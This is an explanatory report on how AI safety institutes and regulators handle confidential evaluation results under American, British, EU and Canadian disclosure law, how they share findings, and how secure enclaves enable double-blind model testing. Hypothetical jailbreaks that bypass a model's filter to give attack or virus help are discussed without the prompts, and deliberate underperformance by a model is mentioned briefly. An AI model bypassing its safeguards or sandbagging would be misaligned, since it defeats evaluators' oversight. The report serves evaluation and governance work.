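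It is unclear whether the developer agreements are cooperative research agreements. NIST has called them memoranda and "agreements" in its announcements, but the statute defines a cooperative research agreement by what the parties do, not by its title. Sharing models and staff time for joint research sounds close to that definition. But NIST used cooperative research agreements by name when it signed up members for its AI safety consortium, so it could have used the name here too. If the memoranda are non-binding, as Jackson wrote, they are probably something else, and the five-year protection would not apply.

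Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that the government could withhold in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and frank discussion before a decision. It might protect an email in which US CAISI and NSA staff argue about how dangerous a model is. It is less likely to protect a finished report that the center has sent to a company or a foreign government, since that is no longer an internal document.

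#### A real request

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the White House framework in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them first, and that nobody outside can check how it chooses (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The suit shows how the government uses FOIA's exemptions on material similar to US CAISI's agreements with developers, though it doesn't concern those agreements.

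In September, the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms that companies accept when they join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

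According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarised the government's letter, the records were:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record on legal authority, withheld under Exemption 5
- 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners who could use a covered model early, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

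Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with it. The Act seems a poor fit for the messages, because a list of customers is not obviously information about a cyber threat or a defence against one. It would fit a developer's report of a security flaw much better. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

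Exemption 1 is also hard to reconcile with the government's earlier position. The executive order classified the process for measuring models but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who defended the secrecy in August by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Three months later, the government treated the framework as a national security secret. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework afterwards. The government can classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only document by document and with the agency's head or another senior official involved.

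Because of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, the government had to list what it was withholding. The list shows that officials were clearing trusted partners as early as 25 June, about five weeks before the date on the framework.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warned in June that the order left no way to get the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. This overstates the law, since people can still file a request, sue and have a judge review the classification, but it has been about right in practice so far. Hickok also accepts that there is a good reason to classify the benchmark, because an adversary who knew its contents could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. That reason is weaker for the framework's rules on who may see a model.

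### British law

UK AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Five exemptions matter most. For three of them, DSIT must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The other two are absolute, so the Act doesn't require DSIT to weigh the public interest.

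| Section | What it covers | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from, or relating to, listed security bodies such as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | No |
| 24 | Information that needs to stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | Information likely to harm relations with another state, or that another state gave in confidence | Yes |
| 41 | Information from someone else, if its release would be a breach of confidence they or others could sue over | No |
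| 43 | Trade secrets, and information likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

UK AISI is not one of the bodies listed in section 23, but the exemption still covers information that a listed body supplied "directly or indirectly", or that relates to one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, which is listed. If the Centre helped with a test of hacking abilities, information about that test would probably be exempt.

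Although section 41 looks absolute, using it still involves weighing the public interest. DSIT must show that somebody could win a claim for breach of confidence, and a court hearing such a claim would consider whether the public interest justified the disclosure. That weighing starts from the assumption that confidences should be respected.

The exemption also covers only information that DSIT obtained from someone else, such as a developer's technical documents. It does not cover UK AISI's own results, at least where they reveal nothing the developer supplied, so Britain has much the same gap as the United States. It may not cover the terms of a negotiated contract either, because in *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006) a tribunal treated a concluded agreement as something both parties had made, not as information one gave the other. A request for the confidentiality terms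 in one of UK AISI's developer contracts might therefore be decided under section 43 and the public-interest test. DSIT would argue that developers will stop cooperating if it publishes their terms. A requester could reply that general rules on who may see test results reveal nothing about how a model works.

UK AISI can use sections 24 and 43 to withhold its own unpublished findings. Section 22A also covers ongoing research that the authority or someone else plans to publish, if early release would harm the project or the people involved. This exemption is subject to the public-interest test too, and it becomes harder to justify if the research is never published.

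### European Union law

The EU's AI Office uses legal powers to get some of its information, so the AI Act includes a confidentiality rule. Under Article 78, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, and others who apply the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act's provisions on general-purpose AI models apply the same rule to documents that developers hand over.

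Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. This may not cover UK AISI and US CAISI, which both stress that they are not regulators. A generous reading might include any public body that works on AI risks, but a cautious lawyer at the AI Office would want a different legal basis before sending either institute a developer's confidential information. The article doesn't require the developer's consent, so a company could have less say over onward sharing by the Commission than by an institute that works through voluntary agreements and has promised to ask.

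The limit applies to confidential information, so it doesn't prevent the AI Office from discussing methods or running joint tests on public models, as it did with Britain and Australia in 2025. The article also preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. Because this clause only preserves powers that exist elsewhere, it is hard to tell how far it would help with an urgent flaw in an American model.

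A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, ask the Commission for documents. The Commission must refuse if releasing a document would undermine public security, defence or international relations, however strong the public interest in releasing it. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest outweighs this.

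If the document came from outside, the Commission must consult whoever supplied it, unless it is already clear whether it can release the document. The Commission normally makes the final decision, but it needs the originator's consent to release sensitive documents in areas such as security and defence that are classified "confidential" or above.

### Canadian law

Canada has the strictest rule for information from allies. Under section 13 of its Access to Information Act, an institution "shall refuse" to disclose anything it obtained in confidence from a foreign government or one of that government's institutions. It may disclose the information only if the supplier consents or makes it public. Otherwise, officials must withhold it, even if they can't show that disclosure would do harm and even if the public has a strong interest in it.

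The rules for the Canadian institute's own findings are much more open. Section 20 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential technical information, but an institution cannot use it to withhold the results of "product or environmental testing" done by the government, unless the testing was done for an outside client for a fee. When the institution releases such results, it must also explain the test methods in writing. Parliament evidently thought that the public should be able to read the government's findings about a product even if the manufacturer objected.

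An AI model is plausibly a product and an evaluation a test of it, but the exception leaves out preliminary testing done to develop test methods, which is much of what young institutes do. Even if the exception applied, other sections would let the government withhold information that could harm international affairs or defence, or expose the vulnerabilities of computer systems. But the Canadian institute would need a reason other than the developer's commercial interests.

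### Originator control

Canada's section 13 and the EU's rule on sensitive documents put into law a version of originator control, the principle that whoever supplies information controls its further distribution. The principle comes from intelligence work, where it also applies to publishing an ally's secret or producing it in court. American agencies mark some documents covered by it "ORCON". The arrangement works mainly because suppliers can stop sharing information if a recipient breaks the rule.

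The rule against disclosing another country's intelligence without its consent is less binding than officials sometimes suggest. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs on what American intelligence had told MI5 about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had objected that the United States might share less if Britain broke the rule. The judges took this objection seriously but did not treat the rule as absolute. An American court's earlier findings about the same treatment also influenced their decision. Parliament later restricted the courts' power to order this kind of disclosure.

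None of the published accounts of the institutes' agreements mentions originator control by name, but contracts and the habits of the security agencies involved probably impose something like it on unreleased models. The rule is more complicated with AI because there may be more than one originator. If a developer supplies a model to US CAISI, which finds a flaw and tells UK AISI, both the developer and US CAISI could claim a say in what UK AISI does with the information. UK AISI might then run its own tests and write a report that mixes information from all three parties. It could share its own results freely only if readers couldn't use them to work out the other parties' information.

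### One flaw and three requests

Suppose a developer gives US CAISI an unreleased model and a confidential description of the filter that blocks dangerous requests. Testers discover a sequence of prompts that gets past the filter and makes the model help plan an attack on a company's network. They write a note containing the developer's description of the filter and a record of the test. US CAISI sends the note to UK AISI in confidence. Later, with permission from the US government and the developer, UK AISI sends it in confidence to the Canadian institute. A journalist hears about the flaw and requests the note in all three countries.

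In the United States, NIST would first check whether the note is classified. It may well be if the test took place in a classified environment or the NSA took part, and NIST would then withhold the whole note under Exemption 1. If the note is unclassified, NIST would normally have to tell the developer about the journalist's request before releasing the developer's information, and the developer could sue to stop the release. The description of the filter would stay secret under Exemption 4.

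The journalist has the best chance of getting the test record. US CAISI wrote it, so Exemption 4 is open to challenge, and Exemption 5 is weak because the center sent the note abroad. NIST would still have a strong case for withholding the prompts if they reveal how the filter works. If NIST's agreement with the developer counts as a cooperative research agreement, NIST could also withhold the rest of the record under the five-year protection. Without that protection, NIST might have to release a few lines showing that a test took place and that the model failed.

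The British request goes to DSIT, and the same note is better protected there. Section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act covers the whole note, because in London even the US government's own test record is confidential information from another state. Section 41 is also available if disclosure would let someone sue for breach of confidence, and the developer probably could. If GCHQ supplied any of the analysis, section 23 would exempt that part absolutely.

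Section 27 still leaves the journalist a public-interest argument. That argument would be weak until the developer fixes the flaw, because publishing the prompts would help attackers and annoy the Americans. It gets stronger after the fix, especially if the journalist asks only whether UK AISI knew about the flaw before the model's release. Section 41 could still block the answer if the developer has a good claim that even that fact was confidential.

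Canada is the simplest case because section 13 requires its institute to refuse to release the note, which it obtained in confidence from a British government institution. The age of the flaw and the public interest make no difference. Only Britain, as the supplier, can legally consent to release, even though the information came from an American company. Under originator control, Britain would presumably ask the US government before agreeing, and the US government would ask the developer.

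If the Canadian institute had repeated the test itself on the released model, its results might count as product testing, and it then couldn't withhold them just to protect the developer's business. It would have to separate them from anything that revealed the contents of the British note, and it might still refuse to release them on the ground that they exposed a weakness in a computer system. A Canadian journalist would therefore do better to ask for the institute's own test results than for material it received from allies.

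In each country, officials can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. The developer may be a better source than any of the three governments. Freedom-of-information laws don't stop a company from describing a flaw in its own model, though a nondisclosure clause in its agreement with the government might.

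## Which findings should go to allies, to developers or to the public?

Confidentiality law mostly determines what an institute may keep secret. It gives much less guidance on whether to publish a finding, send it to an ally or give it only to the developer when all three are lawful. Three published schemes, none of them binding, are meant to provide that guidance. A researcher wrote one for the British and American institutes, an industry body wrote one for biology tests, and the Canadian institute wrote one for the Network.

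### Thurnherr's rule for sharing with allies

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, starts from an imbalance within the Network. Britain and the United States are home to frontier developers, so their institutes can get information that most other members can't. When the Network first met, its members promised to share research and test results only "as appropriate". Thurnherr's rule is an attempt to work out when that is. An institute asks three questions about a piece of information:

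1. Would sharing it build trust, help other institutes do their work, bring members closer to agreement or do some other good?
2. Does it include sensitive or proprietary content?
3. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

The institute asks the last two questions only if sharing would do some good. If both answers are no, the information is what Thurnherr calls a "No Brainer", and the institute should share it with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should keep it from the Network for now but might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the information is in a "Gray Area", and the institute decides case by case according to its own country's priorities.

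The question about proprietary content is meant to protect the institute's access to models, which depends on developers' goodwill. The question about leaks matters because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A leak can do damage even if it contains nothing as valuable as the model itself. Thurnherr points out that test results alone could steer a rival towards research it hadn't thought promising.

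Under this rule, the No Brainers include testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. The Gray Area includes unfinished research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods and results on released models. High Trust covers access to unreleased models, developers' proprietary information and reports of cyberattacks on developers.

Results from pre-deployment testing move from High Trust to the Gray Area when the developer releases the model. Before release, a leak could give commercial competitors valuable information, and the developer would blame the institute. A rival government might also use the results to catch up. After release, anyone can test the model, so a leak presumably gives away less. The results still don't become No Brainers, because a developer may resent an institute that sends detailed findings abroad without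 asking. The June 2024 exchange fits this rule, since UK AISI gave its results on an unreleased Claude model to one trusted ally rather than to a group.

A weakness of the rule is that the size of the benefit makes no difference after the first question. Suppose an institute discovers that a chatbot used in many countries' hospitals will reveal patient records to anyone who types a certain phrase. Allies would benefit greatly from knowing this, but the phrase is dangerous if it leaks, so under the rule the institute should not share the finding with the Network. The institute could avoid this problem by sending a warning without the phrase. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and recommends splitting them.

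Thurnherr also mentions that institutes may stop repeating one another's work if they share too much, a risk the rule leaves out. Such repetition exposed Singapore's faulty maths score in the Network's pilot.

The rule only covers sharing between governments. An institute that follows it to the end still won't know whether to publish.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Developers face similar choices about their own tests. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out who should see which information. The tiers reflect discussions among the Forum's member firms, which have a commercial interest in how much the public hears about flaws in their models.

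| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the area of biology, the type of test, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings in outline and the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Detailed accounts of how someone might cause harm, in-depth methods, full analysis and an outline of how the testers boosted the model's abilities |
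| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

Evaluators are supposed to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An attention hazard is the risk that a report alerts someone to a way of misusing AI, even if it contains no instructions. The Forum also leans towards secrecy when experts disagree. Many experts wanted developers to publish how they boost a model's abilities for a test, but there was no consensus, so this information went into Tier 2.

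For eight of the 18 items on the Forum's full list, the tier can depend on what the test finds. The models' names, the example tasks and the main findings normally belong in Tier 1, but evaluators may have to hold them back if the test reveals a flaw that someone could exploit. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous. Outsiders need evidence to check such a claim, and that evidence is less useful to an attacker. If the model is found to be dangerous, the public might learn only its overall risk level.

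Withholding detail about alarming results is sensible for any single report, but over many reports it would skew what the public knows, because reassuring results would come with much more detail. It could also backfire, because if a developer usually publishes its example tasks and then stops, a careful reader may guess that the results were alarming.

The Forum says evaluators may share details of a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a period set in advance, such as 12 months.

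### The Canadian institute's three audiences

The Canadian institute's essay for the Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), starts from the opposite position, advising evaluators to be as open as they can by default and then decide deliberately what to withhold. The advice is for all evaluators, including developers, government bodies and independent researchers.

At a minimum, an evaluator should publish the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. For example, if a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right is not clearly better. Readers need this information to interpret a score, and publishing it would rarely help an attacker.

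How much the evaluator reveals depends on the audience. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, but not enough to help someone misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and evaluation networks, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the vulnerabilities, because they have to fix them.

The essay lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold from the public, which is how it puts selective disclosure into practice:

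- **Dangerous test questions.** Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the data set, and perhaps publish some harmless invented examples.
- **Insights from attacks on the model.** A full account of a successful jailbreak would show readers how to repeat it.
- **Questions that developers might train on.** Evaluators should keep back a large share of these. They can then compare a model's scores on secret and published questions to look for signs that the published ones got into its training data.

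The essay suggests that the Network's members are suited to keeping questions secret because they are impartial. How many questions to withhold is still under debate.

The default of openness may change less than it appears to, because most of the exceptions cover tests of help with weapons and hacking, which are a large part of what the institutes do. The essay also recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's risks but gives no procedure for working out what is proportionate, so two evaluators could both follow it in good faith and publish very different amounts.

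### One jailbreak under all three schemes

Suppose UK AISI discovers that a certain way of phrasing questions makes a released chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The trick works on 60 of 100 test questions, and the developer hasn't fixed it yet. UK AISI has to decide who gets the exact wording, who learns which model failed, and who learns that any model failed.

Under Thurnherr's rule, the wording is High Trust because it would help allies test other models but would be dangerous if it leaked. UK AISI could give it to US CAISI but shouldn't send it to the other members of the Network. Thurnherr's list of categories suggests the Gray Area instead, because it puts both detailed test methods and results on released models there. The list describes typical cases, so the rule should probably take priority for a jailbreak that still works. The 60% figure alone fits the Gray Area better,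 because it doesn't tell anyone how to repeat the attack, but the developer might object to its circulation.

The Forum's tiers would keep the wording in Tier 3, shared only with the developer and with security agencies that have decisions to make about it. A foreign institute might qualify if it had to decide something, such as whether to warn its own government, but not if it were merely interested. Even a statement that some unnamed model is vulnerable belongs in Tier 2, so the public might not be told even that before the fix.

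The Forum gives inconsistent advice on naming the model. It tells evaluators to reveal the name if the model is already publicly available, since outside experts can then help with the problem, but it also tells them not to publish the name if the model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. The invented chatbot meets both conditions. Given the Forum's general caution, UK AISI would probably withhold the name until the developer had fixed the flaw.

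Under the Canadian scheme, UK AISI could send the wording securely to the developer and to other members of the Network, which the essay names as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods. It would then publish what it could without letting readers work out the trick, which might include the purpose of the test, a general description of the questions, and the 60% success rate with its confidence interval of roughly 50% to 69%. It is less clear whether UK AISI should name the chatbot. The essay's minimum includes the model's version, but evaluators should also leave out anything that could help an attacker, and naming the chatbot would show an attacker which system to target.

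None of the schemes would have UK AISI publish the wording while it still works. The Forum and the Canadian institute both want the developer to have it, and Thurnherr presumably takes this for granted. They disagree most clearly about whether the other members of the Network should get it. Thurnherr would keep it from them, the Forum would want to know what they need it for, and the Canadian institute would trust them with it. Each position suits its author's circumstances or intended readers. Thurnherr was advising the two institutes with the most to lose, the Forum speaks for developers, and the Canadian institute would probably receive such findings more often than it supplied them.

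They also differ on what the public should learn before the fix. Only the Canadian scheme pushes UK AISI to publish something about the failure. An early warning is useful only if people can act on it. For example, a company that runs the chatbot in its own product could add checks, but it would need to know which model was vulnerable.

Once the developer has fixed every copy of the model, a leak is less dangerous, and under the Forum's scheme UK AISI could tell more people about the flaw. But if anyone can download the model, old copies stay vulnerable indefinitely, and only the time limit would end the secrecy. The same wording might also work on another company's chatbot. In that case, publishing would still be unsafe after the first developer's fix, and the other company would need to know about the flaw too.

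### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings had already gone through several rounds of private disclosure. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

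The private stage had probably lasted for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration and the developers had been discussing the subject since the summer. The United States then informed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). At least one other company, the internet security firm Cloudflare, also knew something. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something" but that he couldn't give all the details yet, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

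The public got its first official notice on 2 December, when three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't say which algorithms it affected. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the discoverers.

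VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and at least one AI safety institute, US CAISI, early on that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This doesn't prove that US CAISI received the weaknesses themselves, and the companies' statement refers only to "the US government". US CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), responded publicly on 3 December by urging organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for these methods.

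Neither the companies' statement nor Whitehouse's account mentions UK AISI. It may have known, but the message that Britain has acknowledged went from one security agency to another. An ally can therefore learn about a frontier model's most sensitive results without using the channel between the institutes. Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, as he would under originator control, although he didn't use the term.

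All three schemes would support withholding the methods. Thurnherr's point about leaked results also helps explain why the algorithms have not been named, since naming them could show a rival's mathematicians where to search. Waiting for a fix suits this case less well, because a developer might repair a jailbreak in days, but here everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them. Britain wants the highest-priority systems to move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and some US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Under the Forum's formula, the secret could last until the slowest organisation had finished, or come out after 12 months while many systems were still exposed.

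The public did get advice it could act on, since organisations can start moving to the new standards without knowing which old algorithm is weak. But they can't easily judge how urgent the move is. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA had called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In the joint statement with the two other agencies, the NSA said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately, while Britain kept its existing timetable. These positions may be compatible, because the NSA's advice was for a narrower group, but outsiders can't check.

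Anthropic had been much more open about two other sets of cryptographic findings that year. In July it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November it published four papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing its results to outside cryptographers and the US government. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a panel of 21 independent experts found the new attack fell far short of breaking either of the two standards concerned.

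In these three cases, Anthropic published when nobody's data was at risk and withheld the details when systems in use were affected. This is close to the Forum's practice of choosing the tier based on the result. It is a reasonable way to prevent harm, but it means outside experts could check the less worrying findings but not the most serious one.

### Who decides, and for how long

All three schemes let whoever holds a finding decide who should receive it. In Thurnherr's scheme that is the institute, guided by its country's priorities, while in the Forum's and the Canadian institute's it is the evaluator. None of the schemes specifies who would settle a dispute, for example if an institute wants to publish a flaw that the developer considers only half fixed.

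The people who sort findings may also have their own reasons for secrecy. A flaw can embarrass a developer that the institute doesn't want to offend. The NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so an unpublished weakness in encryption could be useful to it. These motives are a reason to have someone else check how findings are sorted, though they don't show that anyone misclassified the December findings.

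It isn't known who made the final decision about those findings. The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely, which could mean anything from asking for advice to following orders. VandeHei reported that the administration also asked them to pause this line of research, but it is unclear whether they all did. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), Khaleej Times interpreted their joint statement as a sign that they were still testing encryption. In that statement, the companies endorsed a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

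Only the Forum suggests a time limit, and it gives 12 months as an example. Thurnherr's classes change when a model is released, but the rule sets no date for reviewing anything still High Trust. The Canadian essay sets no expiry date for withheld material. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government haven't announced when they will name the affected algorithms.

No scheme includes a way to appeal a decision either. An ally that doesn't receive a finding, or a researcher who thinks the public should have it, can only ask again or file a freedom-of-information request. Members of Congress can ask for a classified briefing, but they may not know whom to invite. On 30 November, two House Democrats, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, requested a briefing on AI's potential to break encryption. The NSA, which issued its warning two days later, is not among the companies and agencies that MeriTalk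 lists as those they wanted to hear from.

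## Can institutes test a model together without revealing the model or the test?

Running a test can reveal the questions or the model before there are any findings to share. If an institute sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model. The developer could instead give the institute the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but anyone who stole them would have the model.

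Test questions often leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark questions. Developers often promise not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator usually can't check. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions instead of their fully private set.

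*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) formally defines the problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. The weights of an unreleased model can easily be in the first overlap. The test questions are in the second only indirectly. The owner doesn't need to read them to have its model tested, but it wants to know that the testers are following the agreed rules, and the easiest way to find out is to watch what they type.

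### How much of a model an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, which combine access to the model itself, information about it, and time.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can learn | What could leak or be misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, and versions without safety training | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Harmful help from a version that doesn't refuse |
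| AL2, "grey-box" | Also the probability of each output token, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do | Clues to the model's size and design, and ways around its safeguards |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also the model's full internal workings, and details of its training data and safety filters | Hidden abilities, and perhaps deliberate underperformance | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, in extreme cases its weights |

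Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model. Evaluators also often have little time. The first two levels assume at least 20 working days, which the EU's code of practice for developers treats as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels describe only what the evaluator sees of the model. An institute with AL3 access through the developer's own servers could still reveal to the developer every question it asked.

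### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation without showing its contents to the machine's operator. In principle, the developer can load its model and the institute can load its test questions without either seeing what the other has supplied.

Suppose UK AISI wants to put 100 secret hacking questions to an unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, it would go roughly like this:

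1. The institute and the developer agree on the test. If their code has to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock version of its model or questions to practise on.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and loads the software. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for proof of what software it is running. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. It then signs the result with a key derived from secrets burned into it at the factory. This is called attestation.
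4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. If the software is open source and builds identically every time, anyone can rebuild it and work out what the hashes should be.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in its model and the institute its questions, both encrypted. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end.
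6. Each side reviews the code that will run and approves it. The enclave won't run anything that only one of them has approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The sixth step is harder than it looks because the code may also be secret. The developer's code for running the model may reveal how the model is built, and the institute's scoring code may reveal what the institute is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts, provided that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list. The list allows multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The institute then doesn't know exactly what the hidden code computes, but it has good reason to believe that the code can't send the institute's questions anywhere.

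The two sides don't have to trust each other with their secrets, but they do have to trust the hardware, because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat the protection if they worked together.

### The pilots

The first trial between an institute and a developer was in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on data its owners don't want to share, ran it with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own. UK AISI supplied five rows of the biology data set CAMEL-bio. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and combined an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, with AMD's protection for the main processor.

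The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the remaining time, about 96% of the total, writing, reviewing and approving the code. This was the pilot's main finding, since asking GPT-2 five questions produces no useful information about AI risk. Only the researcher who started the test received its output.

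The pilot didn't protect any real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that both the model and the questions were public, and that the security features needed for confidential ones were still missing. The outside researcher could also see the model's design, which wouldn't be acceptable for an unreleased Claude.

US CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will use OpenMined's PySyft software to study ways to evaluate AI when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. The announcement doesn't name a model, test set or hardware, or report any results. Its examples of what the research might help measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, not weapons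 or hacking, though it lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality. Under this type of agreement, NIST may keep some research results confidential for up to five years.

A more realistic trial with Google DeepMind followed in August. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was already on sale but whose weights are secret. The Singaporean institute tested it with private prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, used prompts from the industry group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

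This is much better evidence that the technique works, since both sides had something to lose. But the technical report gives no scores and doesn't say how many prompts the evaluators used, so outsiders learned nothing about Gemini's safety. There were also gaps in the protection:

- Google couldn't rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
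- Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, although its source code is open.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, so the company that the evaluators were hiding their prompts from operated the machine and vouched for its software. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and the enclave was still more secure than an ordinary Google server. An institute with a more dangerous test set would probably want a different company to host the enclave.

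Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues haven't yet run the system across many machines, and according to the 2024 pilot's account, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

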